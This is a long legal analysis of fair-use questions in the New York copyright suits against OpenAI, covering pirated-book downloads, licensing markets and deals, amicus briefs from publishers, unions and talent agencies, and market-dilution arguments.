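The last reply is the strongest, but courts must also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs say nobody would buy books if downloading them free were legal. OpenAI says the comparison should be with other transformative uses like its own. Fifty AI developers each downloading one copy of a $15 paperback would cost its publisher $750 in sales, while fifty million readers doing the same would put the publisher out of business. Much of the factor four argument about piracy depends on which group Stein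 considers, and the developers seem the fairer comparison if he accepts that the download and the training were one use.

The authors also argue that downloading can do harm by helping to keep pirate sites going. Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that this might count against a company, but the plaintiffs there had no evidence of it. The New York authors quote shadow library operators who said their sites "were dying" until AI companies came to them for data. That is good evidence that the industry helped the sites, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's early downloads did.

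### One book under each approach

Suppose OpenAI wanted a novel for GPT-3 and could have bought the paperback for $15 and scanned it for another $5. Instead, an employee downloaded it free from Library Genesis. OpenAI trained on the file and deleted it a few years later. Suppose also that Judge Stein thinks the training by itself was fair use.

Under Alsup's broader view, OpenAI is liable for the download, and using the books for training doesn't excuse it. Under the bad faith approach, the employee's knowledge counts against OpenAI but probably isn't enough to change the result, as in *NXIVM*. Under Sag's approach, Stein has to decide whether it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to pay $20 and do some work for each book. A million books would cost $20 million, which is a lot for a small nonprofit but only 2 percent of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

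Small changes to the facts separate the approaches further.

| Change to the example | Separate infringement | Bad faith | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The download infringes | Counts against OpenAI, probably not decisively | Counts against OpenAI if buying and scanning was reasonable |
| No copies of the novel are for sale | Unclear, because Alsup was writing about books that were otherwise available | Still counts | Counts for little |
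| The employee wrongly believes the site has permission | The download still infringes | Does not count | No change |
| OpenAI buys the paperback a year later | The download still infringes, though damages may be lower | Still counts | The harm mostly disappears |

The approaches also expose OpenAI to different losses. If the download is a separate infringement, OpenAI pays damages for it but keeps a favorable ruling on training. A court would weigh bad faith and lawful access in the same fair use analysis as the training. OpenAI is less likely to lose that way, but a loss would mean that training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the pirated books was unlawful too. Sag's approach is better for OpenAI than Alsup's on most facts, but worse if the authors win.

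### The facts that could need a trial

Stein could avoid a trial on the downloads by adopting either side's preferred rule. If downloading a book that is for sale always infringes, OpenAI's admissions about Library Genesis are almost enough for the plaintiffs to win. If a transformative purpose makes every step toward it fair use, OpenAI wins as long as training was its only purpose.

The authors deny that OpenAI downloaded books only for training, in a footnote that mentions "multiple other uses" before the text is redacted. They use the same point to distinguish *Kadrey*, where Judge Chhabria found that Meta had downloaded books only for training. If the redacted evidence is solid, OpenAI might not avoid a trial even under its own theory.

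Sag's test would probably need a trial as well. Neither side's main brief says much about what it would have cost to buy and scan the books in 2018 or 2019, or whether OpenAI considered doing so. Bad faith would be easier to resolve without a trial, since OpenAI has given up its good-faith defense and *NXIVM* lets a judge assume bad faith and still find the use fair.

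## License deals as evidence of a market for training data

Buying a $15 paperback doesn't give the buyer permission to train a model on it. Publishers can sell that permission separately, and the plaintiffs say they lost money because OpenAI trained without it. The claim covers text that OpenAI obtained lawfully, so it applies to the news articles and the later models as well as the pirated books.

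### *Texaco* and the circularity problem

In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit held that unpaid license fees can count as harm under factor four. There was little evidence that the oil company's photocopying had reduced subscriptions to the *Journal of Catalysis*. But Texaco could have bought a license from the Copyright Clearance Center, which had been collecting photocopying fees from companies since the 1970s. The court counted the fees Texaco had not paid and ruled against it, two to one.

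This reasoning can be circular. Suppose a publisher says it lost $100 when a laboratory copied an article without a license. The laboratory owed the $100 only if the copying was not fair use, yet the court is supposed to use the $100 to decide whether the copying was fair use. By that logic every fair use does harm, because even a critic who quotes a poem could have paid the poet.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the majority counted only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." Poets don't normally sell critics permission to ridicule their poems, so a critic's unpaid fee doesn't count as a loss. Texaco's unpaid fees did count, because the Copyright Clearance Center was already selling licenses to other companies.

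Judge Dennis Jacobs, who dissented, pointed out that the reasoning was also circular in the other direction. A real market for photocopying licenses would not form until courts held that companies needed them, but courts were looking for a market before they would hold that. The same problem arises with AI training. The first big news deal came in July 2023, after copyright suits against AI companies had begun, and nobody can say how many of the later deals developers would have signed if they had been sure of winning.

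The Copyright Alliance relies on *Texaco* to argue that "robust" licensing markets for training exist and that harm to them counts against fair use. It also cites *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), in which a copy shop bound excerpts from books into course packs without paying the publishers. The Sixth Circuit counted the lost fees as market harm because publishers were already collecting such fees from other copy shops.

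The Copyright Clearance Center joined the case as an amicus, filing ECF 2304 with the Association of American Publishers, the Independent Book Publishers Association and STM, a trade group for scientific publishers. They tell Stein that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable" (quoted by Albanese). Almost the same passage appears in the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), which the group filed in August with STM and the News/Media Alliance in a California case over the Mosaic language models. In the Mosaic brief, the publishers set out the licensing argument in detail, saying that the AI market is far from the "theoretical" kind that raises the circularity problem because developers are already buying.

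### What the buyers paid for

AI companies have signed many licensing contracts. The Copyright Alliance cites agreements for news, images and music, and the publishers' Mosaic brief adds some for books and journals. Such a contract may give an AI company permission to train, a reliable feed of paywalled text, or the right to show users a summary or a picture. Only the first is the license that the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have bought for training.

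| Agreement | Announced or reported | What the AI company got | Public price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of the AP's text archive | None |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Summaries in ChatGPT, including of paywalled articles, and training | None |
| Informa and Microsoft | May 2024 | Academic content for improving AI systems | Initial fee above $10 million |
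| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | Training on selected nonfiction books for three years | $5,000 a title, half to the author |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, and training | $20 million to $25 million a year, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| Universal Music and Stability AI | October 2025 | Joint development of music-making tools | None |
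| Getty Images and Perplexity | October 2025 | Display of images in search results | None |
| Warner Music and Stability AI | November 2025 | Joint development of music-making tools | None |
| Three major record companies and Klay | November 2025 | Training a music model on their recordings | None |
| Universal Music and Nvidia | January 2026 | Joint work on tools for finding and making music | None |

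The Getty agreement is poor evidence of a market for training data, since Perplexity paid to display Getty's images to users. Several other deals in the Mosaic brief have the same problem. The AP's 2025 agreement with Google, for example, supplies current news to the Gemini chatbot. Such licenses are more relevant to the news publishers' claims about retrieval.

Sag argued for this distinction in a November 2025 article. His best example is Reddit, which has deals with both Google and OpenAI. Reddit's users own what they write and give the company only a non-exclusive license, so Reddit could not sue an AI developer for copyright infringement. It can still sell access, which a developer might well pay for because a direct feed is more reliable than software that scrapes the site and fails whenever the layout changes.

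Sag is less convincing about the news deals. He describes OpenAI's contracts with Axel Springer and News Corp as a fee for paywalled content plus a license to deliver summaries. But when OpenAI announced the Axel Springer deal, it said the publisher's articles would also help train its models. Sag accepts that some deals include permission to train, but doubts that any cover only that. The HarperCollins agreement seems to cover only training, since Microsoft paid for training and the contract limited how much of a book the model could reproduce.

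That agreement is probably the authors' best evidence, because the buyer is a defendant in this case. The Times's contract with Amazon similarly helps the news plaintiffs, because one of them has now sold permission to train on its articles. The contract's price is harder to use, because Amazon pays one sum for both training and showing excerpts, and outsiders don't know how the parties would divide it.

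Estimates of the total market are weaker evidence than individual contracts. The Association of American Publishers values the market at $7.47 billion and says it will reach $52.4 billion in a decade. These figures come from a commercial report on training datasets of every kind, including data for the automotive and healthcare industries. They could therefore cover data that publishers don't own, such as labeled street footage for self-driving cars. EFF, the digital rights group that supports the defendants, gives a figure of $2.5 billion for licensed training data. It adds that using such data is "almost certainly fair use," which would make the size of the market irrelevant.

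### Whether an owner can sell permission for a transformative use

Sag makes EFF's point as the first reply in his brief, arguing that copyright owners have no right to control the market for transformative uses, so an unpaid fee for such a use isn't a loss. The rule comes from a parody case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The Supreme Court said factor four protects markets that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop," and few songwriters would license a song making fun of their own.

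The publishers answer that training is nothing like parody, because they are happy to license it and many already have. In New York, that argument conflicts with *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), though it would be a good one in some other courts. Dorling Kindersley wanted to print small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band. The owner of the posters was willing to sell permission, and other publishers had paid it for similar uses, but the two sides could not agree on terms and Dorling Kindersley printed the images anyway. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and held that the unpaid fee did not count as market harm. The Mosaic brief cites the case as an example of a fair use that the publishers rely on themselves, but does not address the holding on fees.

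*HathiTrust* is worse for the plaintiffs. The authors in that case argued that the libraries' search tool would destroy a future market for licensing books for digital search. The Second Circuit replied that lost licensing revenue counts only when the use substitutes for the original.

The plaintiffs' best response is *TVEyes*, in which the Second Circuit counted Fox's lost license fees even though it considered the service somewhat transformative. So Sag's rule doesn't cover every use with a transformative element. The difference may again be that TVEyes delivered the owner's work and HathiTrust did not. If so, a fee for retrieval could count when the answer delivers a publisher's text, but a fee for training would count only if the model's output replaces the originals.

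The license deals help the plaintiffs less than their number suggests. If Judge Stein finds training highly transformative and sees no substitution, he should disregard the licensing fees under *Bill Graham* and *HathiTrust*, however many contracts there are. If he finds that training serves the same purpose as the books, the fees count, but the plaintiffs will already have won most of the argument. The contracts could change the outcome only if he finds training somewhat transformative, like the service in *TVEyes*.

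The argument about purpose in the music groups' brief (ECF 2393) also bears on licensing. The groups include the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the National Music Publishers' Association, and their members are suing Anthropic and the music generators Suno and Udio. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers* that the groups first argue that courts must look at why a developer copied a particular work. They say a model takes in bluegrass to produce substitutes that sound like bluegrass, not to learn about "music at large." If Stein agreed, the parallel with *Bill Graham* would fail and the unpaid fees would count against OpenAI.

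In March, the RIAA and seven other groups backed music publishers who are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Their *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) concentrates on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Pryor Cashman, the law firm that asked the court to accept the brief, also describes it that way.

A market for training data is easiest to show in music. Three companies control a large share of commercially valuable recordings, so a developer like Klay can get most of what it needs from a few contracts. The developer of a general-purpose language model needs text from a far wider range of owners.

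Trial judges have disagreed about whether lost fees for licensing training data count as market harm. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them. The publishers complain that neither judge acknowledged the duty to consider potential markets. That is a little unfair to Chhabria, who explained that counting the fees would be circular. In *ROSS*, Judge Bibas held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to weigh against fair use, and the Association of American Publishers defended that finding on appeal. But Bibas had not found the use transformative, so his ruling is consistent with the New York cases.

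### Paying to avoid a lawsuit

Sag's second reply is that a license may show only that the buyer wanted to avoid litigation. Universal Music's 2025 license to Udio, for instance, came with the settlement of Universal's lawsuit against the company. A developer that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing a $100 million claim could sensibly pay up to $20 million to settle, plus the legal fees it would save. That payment would reflect the developer's doubts about the law, and it would fall to zero if a court ruled that training was fair use.

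Texaco could also have argued that companies bought licenses because they feared lawsuits. That fear is part of the reason anyone pays for a copyright license. Companies that bought photocopying licenses in the 1980s were presumably worried about being sued too, and the Second Circuit still counted the fees when it weighed market harm.

The reply is more persuasive as a reason for a court not to infer too much from OpenAI's own purchases. OpenAI can think it has a good defense and still pay the Associated Press. The Second Circuit said in *Bill Graham* that a publisher's willingness to pay for some images does not stop it from claiming fair use of others. A contrary rule would punish developers for signing the deals that publishers want.

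### Clearing rights across the web

Sag's third and most ambitious reply is that getting permission for training data on the scale of the internet is "literally impossible." OpenAI says that arranging a license for a single book would usually cost more than the permission is worth, and Sag extends this argument to the whole web.

People who favor licensing often point to ASCAP, an American organization that collects performance royalties for songwriters and music publishers. Sag answers that ASCAP saves money by not sending small payments. It mails a check only when a member is owed at least $100, and makes a direct deposit only when the member is owed at least $1. It can do this fairly because there is data on which songs people play, but nobody can reliably trace which books or posts influenced a model's answer. Sag concludes that an ASCAP for language models would have to divide its money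 equally among everyone who wrote anything in the training data.

Some invented figures illustrate how widely this argument applies. Suppose AI developers pay $1 billion a year into a fund for a billion works, and that it costs $5 to find and pay an ordinary owner and $500,000 to negotiate with a large publisher.

| Who shares the invented fund | Payment to each | Cost of arranging each payment | Left for the owner |
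|---|---|---|---|
| A billion owners with one work each | $1 | $5 | Nothing |
| 50 million owners with 20 works each | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| 20 publishers, who take the whole fund | $50 million | $500,000 | $49.5 million |
| 20 publishers with a million works each, paid $1 a work | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Sag is clearly right in the first row, where distributing $1 billion would cost $5 billion. Licensing looks easy in the third row only because the publishers are paid for 980 million works that belong to other people. In the last row, the publishers are paid at the same rate as everyone else, and the deal is still worth making. Grouping works makes each permission cheaper to arrange but doesn't make the works more valuable.

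Judging by the second row, "impossible" seems too strong as a statement about money. The result changes if each owner has more works or if the fund is ten times as big. Common Crawl records the web address of every page it collects, so a fund could also pay by the number of words taken from each site instead of dividing the money equally. Microsoft paid HarperCollins a flat rate without tracing any book's influence.

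But some authors can't be found, however much a developer is willing to pay. Someone who posted advice about carburetors under a pseudonym in 2009 may be dead, and the forum may no longer exist. A developer that needed permission for every page would have to leave out that post and a large part of the web. Sag doubts that anyone could build a leading model from what remained.

Sag also thinks that the copyright owners who are easy to find don't have enough text. He estimates that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. The estimate doesn't account for the quality of the text, and Sag allows that the Times's articles might be worth paying for as "the cherry on top."

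### Books, news and everything else

The plaintiffs are well-known novelists and news companies, whom OpenAI could easily have found, unlike people who posted anonymously on old forums. Sag's argument about the web doesn't show that a developer couldn't license the data that is easy to license and claim fair use for the rest.

The Copyright Office said in 2025 that unlicensed training should count against fair use under factor four where licenses are available to meet developers' needs, but that there is no working market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. This approach fits *Texaco* fairly well, although *Bill Graham* remains an obstacle if training is transformative. It would also give large companies a right to payment that a blogger might not have, even if the blogger's writing is better.

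The market for news is the better established of the two. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so one contract can cover millions of articles, and many large publishers have signed such contracts. Meta's deal with News Corp, which The Guardian reported in March 2026, was worth $150 million.

Books are harder to license because the publisher may not own the training rights. HarperCollins had to ask its authors one by one whether they wanted to take part. Intermediaries are trying to make this easier. According to Publishers Weekly's *Book Biz to Big Tech* (2025), the licensing platform Created by Humans partners with the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, and the Copyright Clearance Center has moved into AI licensing. Sag questions whether rights holders have authorized the Center to sell the licenses it offers. Because the Center is also an amicus with licenses to sell, its assurance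 that licensing is practical needs some support from completed sales.

The price of $5,000 a book is also weak evidence of what a large collection would cost. At that rate, a million books would cost $5 billion. Microsoft chose those titles, and a developer buying in bulk would expect to pay much less per book. The publishers point out that AI companies are extremely valuable, with Databricks, which owns Mosaic, valued at $188 billion. But a high valuation shows at most that a company could raise the money, not that the owners of a million books are ready to sell.

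The two sides also disagree about who would benefit from compulsory payment. EFF, like the Justice Department, fears that it would favor the richest companies. The publishers say licensing would help smaller developers, which lack the means to collect huge datasets themselves. Kang reports that the Open Markets Institute argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. The law professors Nguyen and Porter want "fair licensing" to replace fair use, but they warn that it could restrict access to knowledge and pay creators only symbolic amounts.

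The timing of the deals complicates the book authors' argument. OpenAI downloaded its first pirated books in 2018 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, before any of the deals in the table. GPT-4o mini, the last model at issue in the book cases, came out in July 2024, four months before news of the HarperCollins agreement, so the authors can't use that agreement to show that OpenAI ignored an established market for training on books. They must instead argue that such a market was "likely to be developed," and that later sales confirm it. The timing is better for the news publishers, since OpenAI was already paying the Associated Press and Axel Springer when it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

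## Performers, writers and talent agencies on consent and pay

HarperCollins had to ask its authors before licensing their books to Microsoft. Actors, directors and screenwriters are often in a weaker position, because the studio usually owns the finished film and can license it without asking them. They rely on contracts that their unions and agents negotiate. Fischer (2026) reports in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* that a recurring theme in these groups' briefs is that AI companies should not get a broad exemption from licensing.

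### The Human Consent Foundation

The actor Cate Blanchett co-founded the foundation as RSL Media in May 2026 with Doug Leeds, Eckart Walther and Nikki Hexum, who is its chief executive, according to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). Leeds and Walther had already helped to create Really Simple Licensing, a machine-readable format in which website owners can state which uses they allow AI companies to make of their content and at what price. Ziff Davis, one of the news plaintiffs, was an early supporter of the format.

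RSL Media has since changed its name to the Human Consent Foundation, partly because "we are not a licensing organization," according to its *Protect Human Creativity*. It runs a free registry of people's wishes about AI. Blanchett launched the registry in June with Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*). It is open to people in the United States and the European Union, according to Dellinger (2026, *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*).

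The system has four steps:

1. A person registers and proves their identity.
2. They mark each use as allowed, allowed with terms (such as payment or credit) or prohibited. The uses include training, generation and imitation, according to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*.
3. The foundation translates these choices into a format that software can read.
4. An AI company's software checks the registry before using the work or the likeness.

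The last step depends on AI companies, and the foundation lists none among its supporters. Legally, an entry in a voluntary registry looks much like a robots.txt file, which Stein treats as only a request.

If developers did check the registry, licensing would be cheaper because they would no longer have to track down owners to ask what they want. But somebody would still have to agree on a price with everyone who chose "allowed with terms." Developers would also need a rule for the billions of pages whose authors never register. They would lose most of the web if they treated those pages as off limits, and treating them as permitted would make the registry an opt-out list.

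The registry first covered rights to a person's identity, meaning their name, image, voice and movement, according to Nelson Meers Foundation's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Protect Identity*. Permission to use these is easier to arrange than permission to use a film or newspaper, because it can come from one person rather than what may be dozens of owners.

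OpenAI could not have checked the registry when it trained the models in the book cases, because the registry opened almost two years after the release of GPT-4o mini, the last of those models. At most, the registry is evidence that a licensing market could develop.

### Which side the foundation's brief supports

The foundation and Creative Artists Agency (CAA) filed their brief (ECF 2417) on October 30. Fischer reports that, besides Blanchett, Steven Soderbergh and Nick Hexum, its supporters include Anne Hathaway, Bette Midler and Madonna, along with coalitions of musicians, voice actors and writers. The brief disputes the technology companies' claim that it is "impossible" to license works for AI training, according to *Cate Blanchett-Led Coalition Challenges OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Battle* (Ray, 2026).

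Reporters disagree about which side the brief supports. Fischer included it among several briefs that support The Times, while Hendrix wrote that the filers said they advocated no outcome. Hendrix is more reliable on the filers' declared position because he was reporting what they told the judge, while Fischer was summarizing a group of briefs somewhat loosely. She wrote that all of them support the argument that AI companies should not be allowed to train on publishers' material, but she also reported that WME, another talent agency, doesn't want to stop AI companies from using creative work.

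Fischer is right about who benefits from the brief, since the brief contradicts one of OpenAI's main practical arguments. But the filers can say that licensing works and take no position on fair use without contradicting themselves. In *Bill Graham*, the publisher could have licensed the concert posters but used them without a license, and it still won.

Blanchett says in the filing that people who want to use "my face, my voice or my image" ask her first. That fairly describes how film and advertising work, but the rules on using a person's face and voice come mostly from state law, not copyright. New York, for example, requires written consent to use a living person's picture or voice in advertising.

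Bette Midler, one of the brief's supporters, brought a well-known case on the difference. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted her to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had a license from the song's copyright owner, which is all that copyright required. Midler sued, and in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) the Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate her rights under California law.

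OpenAI has already accepted something close to Blanchett's rule for likenesses, and could do so without conceding anything about novels or news articles. In October 2025, after people used its video app Sora 2 to imitate the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, CAA and others affirming an opt-in policy for voices and likenesses.

### What the unions know about paying for reuse

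SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the two Writers Guilds filed a joint brief (ECF 2332) supporting the plaintiffs. Fischer quotes them as aiming to defend the livelihoods of more than 250,000 entertainment and media workers. Few other amici have as much experience paying large numbers of people for the reuse of old work.

Residuals are the usual way to pay performers and writers when a company shows a film or program again. The union negotiates a formula with the studios. When a channel reruns an episode, the studio applies the formula to everyone it covers and sends the money through the union or directly, with some checks for only a few cents.

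Hollywood has made tiny residual payments for decades, which partly answers Sag's view that tiny payments would make a licensing system for AI pointless. ASCAP, which Sag cites as an organization that avoids sending such payments, has joined the music groups' brief for the plaintiffs.

A studio can calculate residuals because it knows who worked on an episode and when a channel showed it. ChatGPT's answers come with no such record, so a flat fee for training would be more practical. After a strike in 1960, the Screen Actors Guild accepted a similar arrangement, giving up residuals on films made before that year in exchange for $2.25 million toward a pension and health plan.

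Residuals are weak evidence about copyright because the actors won them through a strike, not a court ruling. The studios owe residuals under contracts they signed, and OpenAI has signed no comparable contract.

The unions' more recent contracts on AI have the same limit. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the studios, which followed another strike, required a producer to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to describe its intended use. If the replica performed scenes in place of the actor, the producer had to pay for the days the actor would have worked. This system of consent is workable, but the producer is dealing with someone it has hired, whose name and agent it knows.

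The Writers Guild and the studios couldn't agree on AI training even after a strike of almost five months. Their 2023 contract only preserved the guild's right to argue that using writers' material to train AI was prohibited. The guild would not have needed that clause if the industry had a settled custom of licensing scripts for training.

Studios usually hire screenwriters on terms that make the studio the legal author of the script. Directors can also have little claim of their own. In *16 Casa Duse v. Merkin* (2015), which binds Stein, the Second Circuit held that a director did not own a separate copyright in his contribution to a short film, even though he had never signed his rights away. If Stein decided that training on scripts required a license, AI companies would mostly have to pay studios, and writers would get only what their union could bargain for.

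The guild seems well aware of this. In December 2024 it urged the studios to sue AI companies over training, because the studios held the copyrights. The book plaintiffs differ in that novelists usually own their copyrights. But novelists are independent contractors, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to set fees together as a union does. The unions' experience is therefore less useful for books than it first appears.

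Journalists at The Intercept, one of the news plaintiffs, joined the Writers Guild of America East in 2017, so the guild has some knowledge of news as well as film and television.

### Agents and well-known plaintiffs' supporters

WME's brief (ECF 2456) is moderate for a filing that supports the plaintiffs. The agency says that AI companies should be able to use creative work, "but that it should be licensed," as Fischer quotes it.

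This position could matter if OpenAI loses, because a court that finds infringement doesn't have to order the defendant to stop. In *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), the Second Circuit said a copyright owner who wants such an order must show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy. That is harder to show for an owner who has been offering to accept payment.

Agents know how to negotiate permission, but they usually do it for one client at a time, which suits famous clients better than unknown ones. Microsoft's HarperCollins deal paid each author $2,500. A literary agent taking the usual 15 percent would earn $375, which would not cover many hours of negotiation. Deals of that size make sense only if the publisher offers everyone the same terms or one agency negotiates for thousands of clients together. WME and CAA could do that better than most, and they would earn commissions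 if courts made licensing compulsory.

The filmmaker Ken Burns (ECF 2406) and the actor Ashley Judd (ECF 2399) joined other briefs for the plaintiffs. Judd has also published a memoir, so she has an interest in how AI companies use books as well as faces.

Burns is known for moving the camera slowly across old photographs. When Apple added a similar feature to its software, Steve Jobs asked him for permission to call it the "Ken Burns effect." Burns, who doesn't do commercial endorsements, agreed after Apple offered equipment that he could give to nonprofits. Apple wanted permission to use his name, but it didn't need a copyright license to pan across a photograph, because nobody owns that technique. In the same way, if a model learns only the techniques of documentary narration from Burns's scripts, he can't claim those techniques, though he or whoever owns the scripts can still object to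 the copying.

### When industry custom counts

Entertainment companies often buy permission that the law may not require. For years, insurers were reluctant to cover a documentary unless the producer had licensed every clip and photograph in it, including short excerpts that were probably fair use. Documentary makers published a statement of best practices in 2005, and within about two years the main insurers had begun to cover fair use claims. If a judge had treated the earlier licensing as proof that copyright law required it, the insurers' caution would have become a legal rule, which is a version of the circularity problem with license fees.

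But custom can matter in New York. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), a television comedy had used a poster of Faith Ringgold's story quilt as set decoration, showing it for less than 30 seconds in total. The Second Circuit overturned a ruling that this was fair use, partly because Ringgold might be able to prove that artists had a market for licensing their work to decorate sets.

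The program in *Ringgold* used the poster for the same purpose as anyone else who hangs up a picture, so the license fee clearly mattered. To apply the case in the same way, Stein would have to find a similar overlap between reading a book and training on it. The performers can tell him that their industry finds people, asks for their consent and pays them, even when the amounts are small, but their experience doesn't help him find that overlap. Whether copyright requires OpenAI to do the same before it trains on text is a legal question that actors' contracts rarely had reason to address.

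### Creators who took the other side

Kevin Kelly, a writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft. He has argued elsewhere that authors will one day pay AI companies to train on their books, because readers will increasingly find ideas through AI. If he is right, authors would lose more by being left out of the training data than by being included without pay.

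Kelly's prediction is more plausible for books of ideas than for novels. A reader who learns about one of his theories from ChatGPT may credit him with it, invite him to speak or buy the book. A novelist gets much less from a model that has learned her plots but never mentions her. Kelly could mark his own books "allowed" under the foundation's system, but his willingness to share them isn't a reason to make reluctant authors share theirs.

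The musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. joined the Chamber of Progress brief, and other creators, including the composer Michael Wall and the comedian Sarah Rose Siskind, also supported the defendants. Their briefs make it harder for either side to claim to speak for artists in general. Midjourney and Runway, which sell tools to artists, argue that generative AI drives human creativity, PayAuthors reports.

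Authors Alliance has a better argument for creators who don't use AI. Kang writes that authors build on existing copyrighted works, so they need fair use themselves. A biographer quotes letters, for example, and the dead subject's family may refuse permission because it dislikes the book. A rule that every use needs consent would give the family a veto. The plaintiffs could answer that a biographer quotes selectively while OpenAI copied whole books, but that answer depends on the details of the copying and is much narrower than the principle that people should always ask first.

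## Predictions that AI works will dilute the market

A license fee pays an author for the copy a company trains on, but not for the sales she loses when readers buy a thriller that ChatGPT wrote instead of one of hers. The plaintiffs want Judge Stein to count those lost sales as market dilution. If he finds training transformative, this argument is probably their best chance of winning on that issue.

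### From the Copyright Office to *Kadrey*

In its May 2025 study of AI training, the Copyright Office set out the theory by reading the word "effect" in factor four broadly. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances the model learned from, and will have more trouble finding them. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory."

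It also mentioned royalty pools, where dilution is easiest to see. Subscribers to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pay a monthly fee to read as much as they like, and Amazon divides a fund among authors according to how many of their pages are read. Suppose the fund is $1 million and subscribers read 200 million pages, so each page earns half a cent. A novelist with a million pages read gets $5,000. If subscribers also read 50 million pages of AI-written books and the fund stays the same, she gets $4,000, even though she hasn't lost any readers. Amazon could prevent this loss by increasing the fund.

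Judge Chhabria adopted the theory the following month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the first time a court had done so, according to Kang. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce parts of the books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments but thought the plaintiffs had missed a better one, that Llama could let people produce endless competing books with very little time or creativity. He expected that kind of harm to defeat fair use in many cases.

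The authors still lost because, Chhabria wrote, they "barely give this issue lip service." Meta had offered expert evidence that its models had not reduced the authors' sales, and the authors answered with speculation. Chhabria listed questions they should have addressed, such as whether AI-generated books compete with human-written ones, how much that competition affects sales, and whether the effect will grow as the models improve.

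Like the Justice Department when it rejected dilution, Sag stresses that Chhabria's remarks were dicta and that the parties had not briefed the subject. Both points are fair, but Stein can adopt Chhabria's reasoning if it persuades him.

Judge Alsup had taken the opposite view two days before Chhabria, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. He reasoned that copyright law aims to encourage original writing and does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless books.

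### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

Dilution is a chain of four claims, and the plaintiffs need some support for each.

| Claim | What would help prove it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the books made the model good at writing books | A comparison with a model trained without them | The other model writes nearly as well |
| People use the model to produce many books cheaply | Data on new releases and how authors made them | The books came from another company's model |
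| Readers choose those books over human-written ones | Sales data that show readers switching | Readers buy both, or would not have bought the human-written book |
| Authors earn less as a result | A fall in income that AI explains better than other causes | Changing tastes, lower prices or more human competitors |

The first claim gets the least attention and may be the hardest to prove. Factor four concerns the effect of the use, which here means the copying. If OpenAI could have trained a model to write salable thrillers using only licensed books and books whose copyrights have expired, much of the market dilution would have happened without any infringement. The authors have already argued that OpenAI didn't need their novels to build a useful general-purpose model, so they have to show that the novels made a difference to the model's fiction in particular.

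Some evidence supports these predictions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in graduate writing programs. Each wrote short passages in the style of award-winning authors, and readers judged them without knowing who or what had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models worked from ordinary prompts. That preference reversed after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works. The median cost was $81 per author.

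The result shows that copying an author's books can make a model much better at imitating that author. But the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, in a second round of copying, and OpenAI is defending only its own training in its motion. Experts preferred the human writers to the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which is closer to what OpenAI has to defend. A model that can write a good passage of a few hundred words also may not be able to write a good novel.

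The second claim may be easier to prove than it looks, because factor four also covers widespread conduct like the defendant's. If several companies trained on the same novels without permission, Stein could consider the books that all their models produce without requiring the authors to trace each one to OpenAI. Tracing them would be difficult, since people usually can't tell from a finished novel whether its writer used ChatGPT or a competitor's model.

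OpenAI (2026) argues that the law doesn't recognize dilution, but it has prepared to contest the facts too. In September 2025 it asked Magistrate Judge Wang to order the authors to hand over documents supporting their claim that ChatGPT had changed financial trends in the book industry. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Authors Must Show Industry Harm Evidence in AI Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI called market harm a "core" issue in the case.

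### The publishers, the unions and the economists

The Authors Guild quotes the book plaintiffs' description of "a torrent of AI-generated books of all types" since the release of ChatGPT. Kang reports that the Association of American Publishers and its co-filers (ECF 2304) warn that publishers could lose "revenues and market visibility" to AI-generated books built on the publishers' own books.

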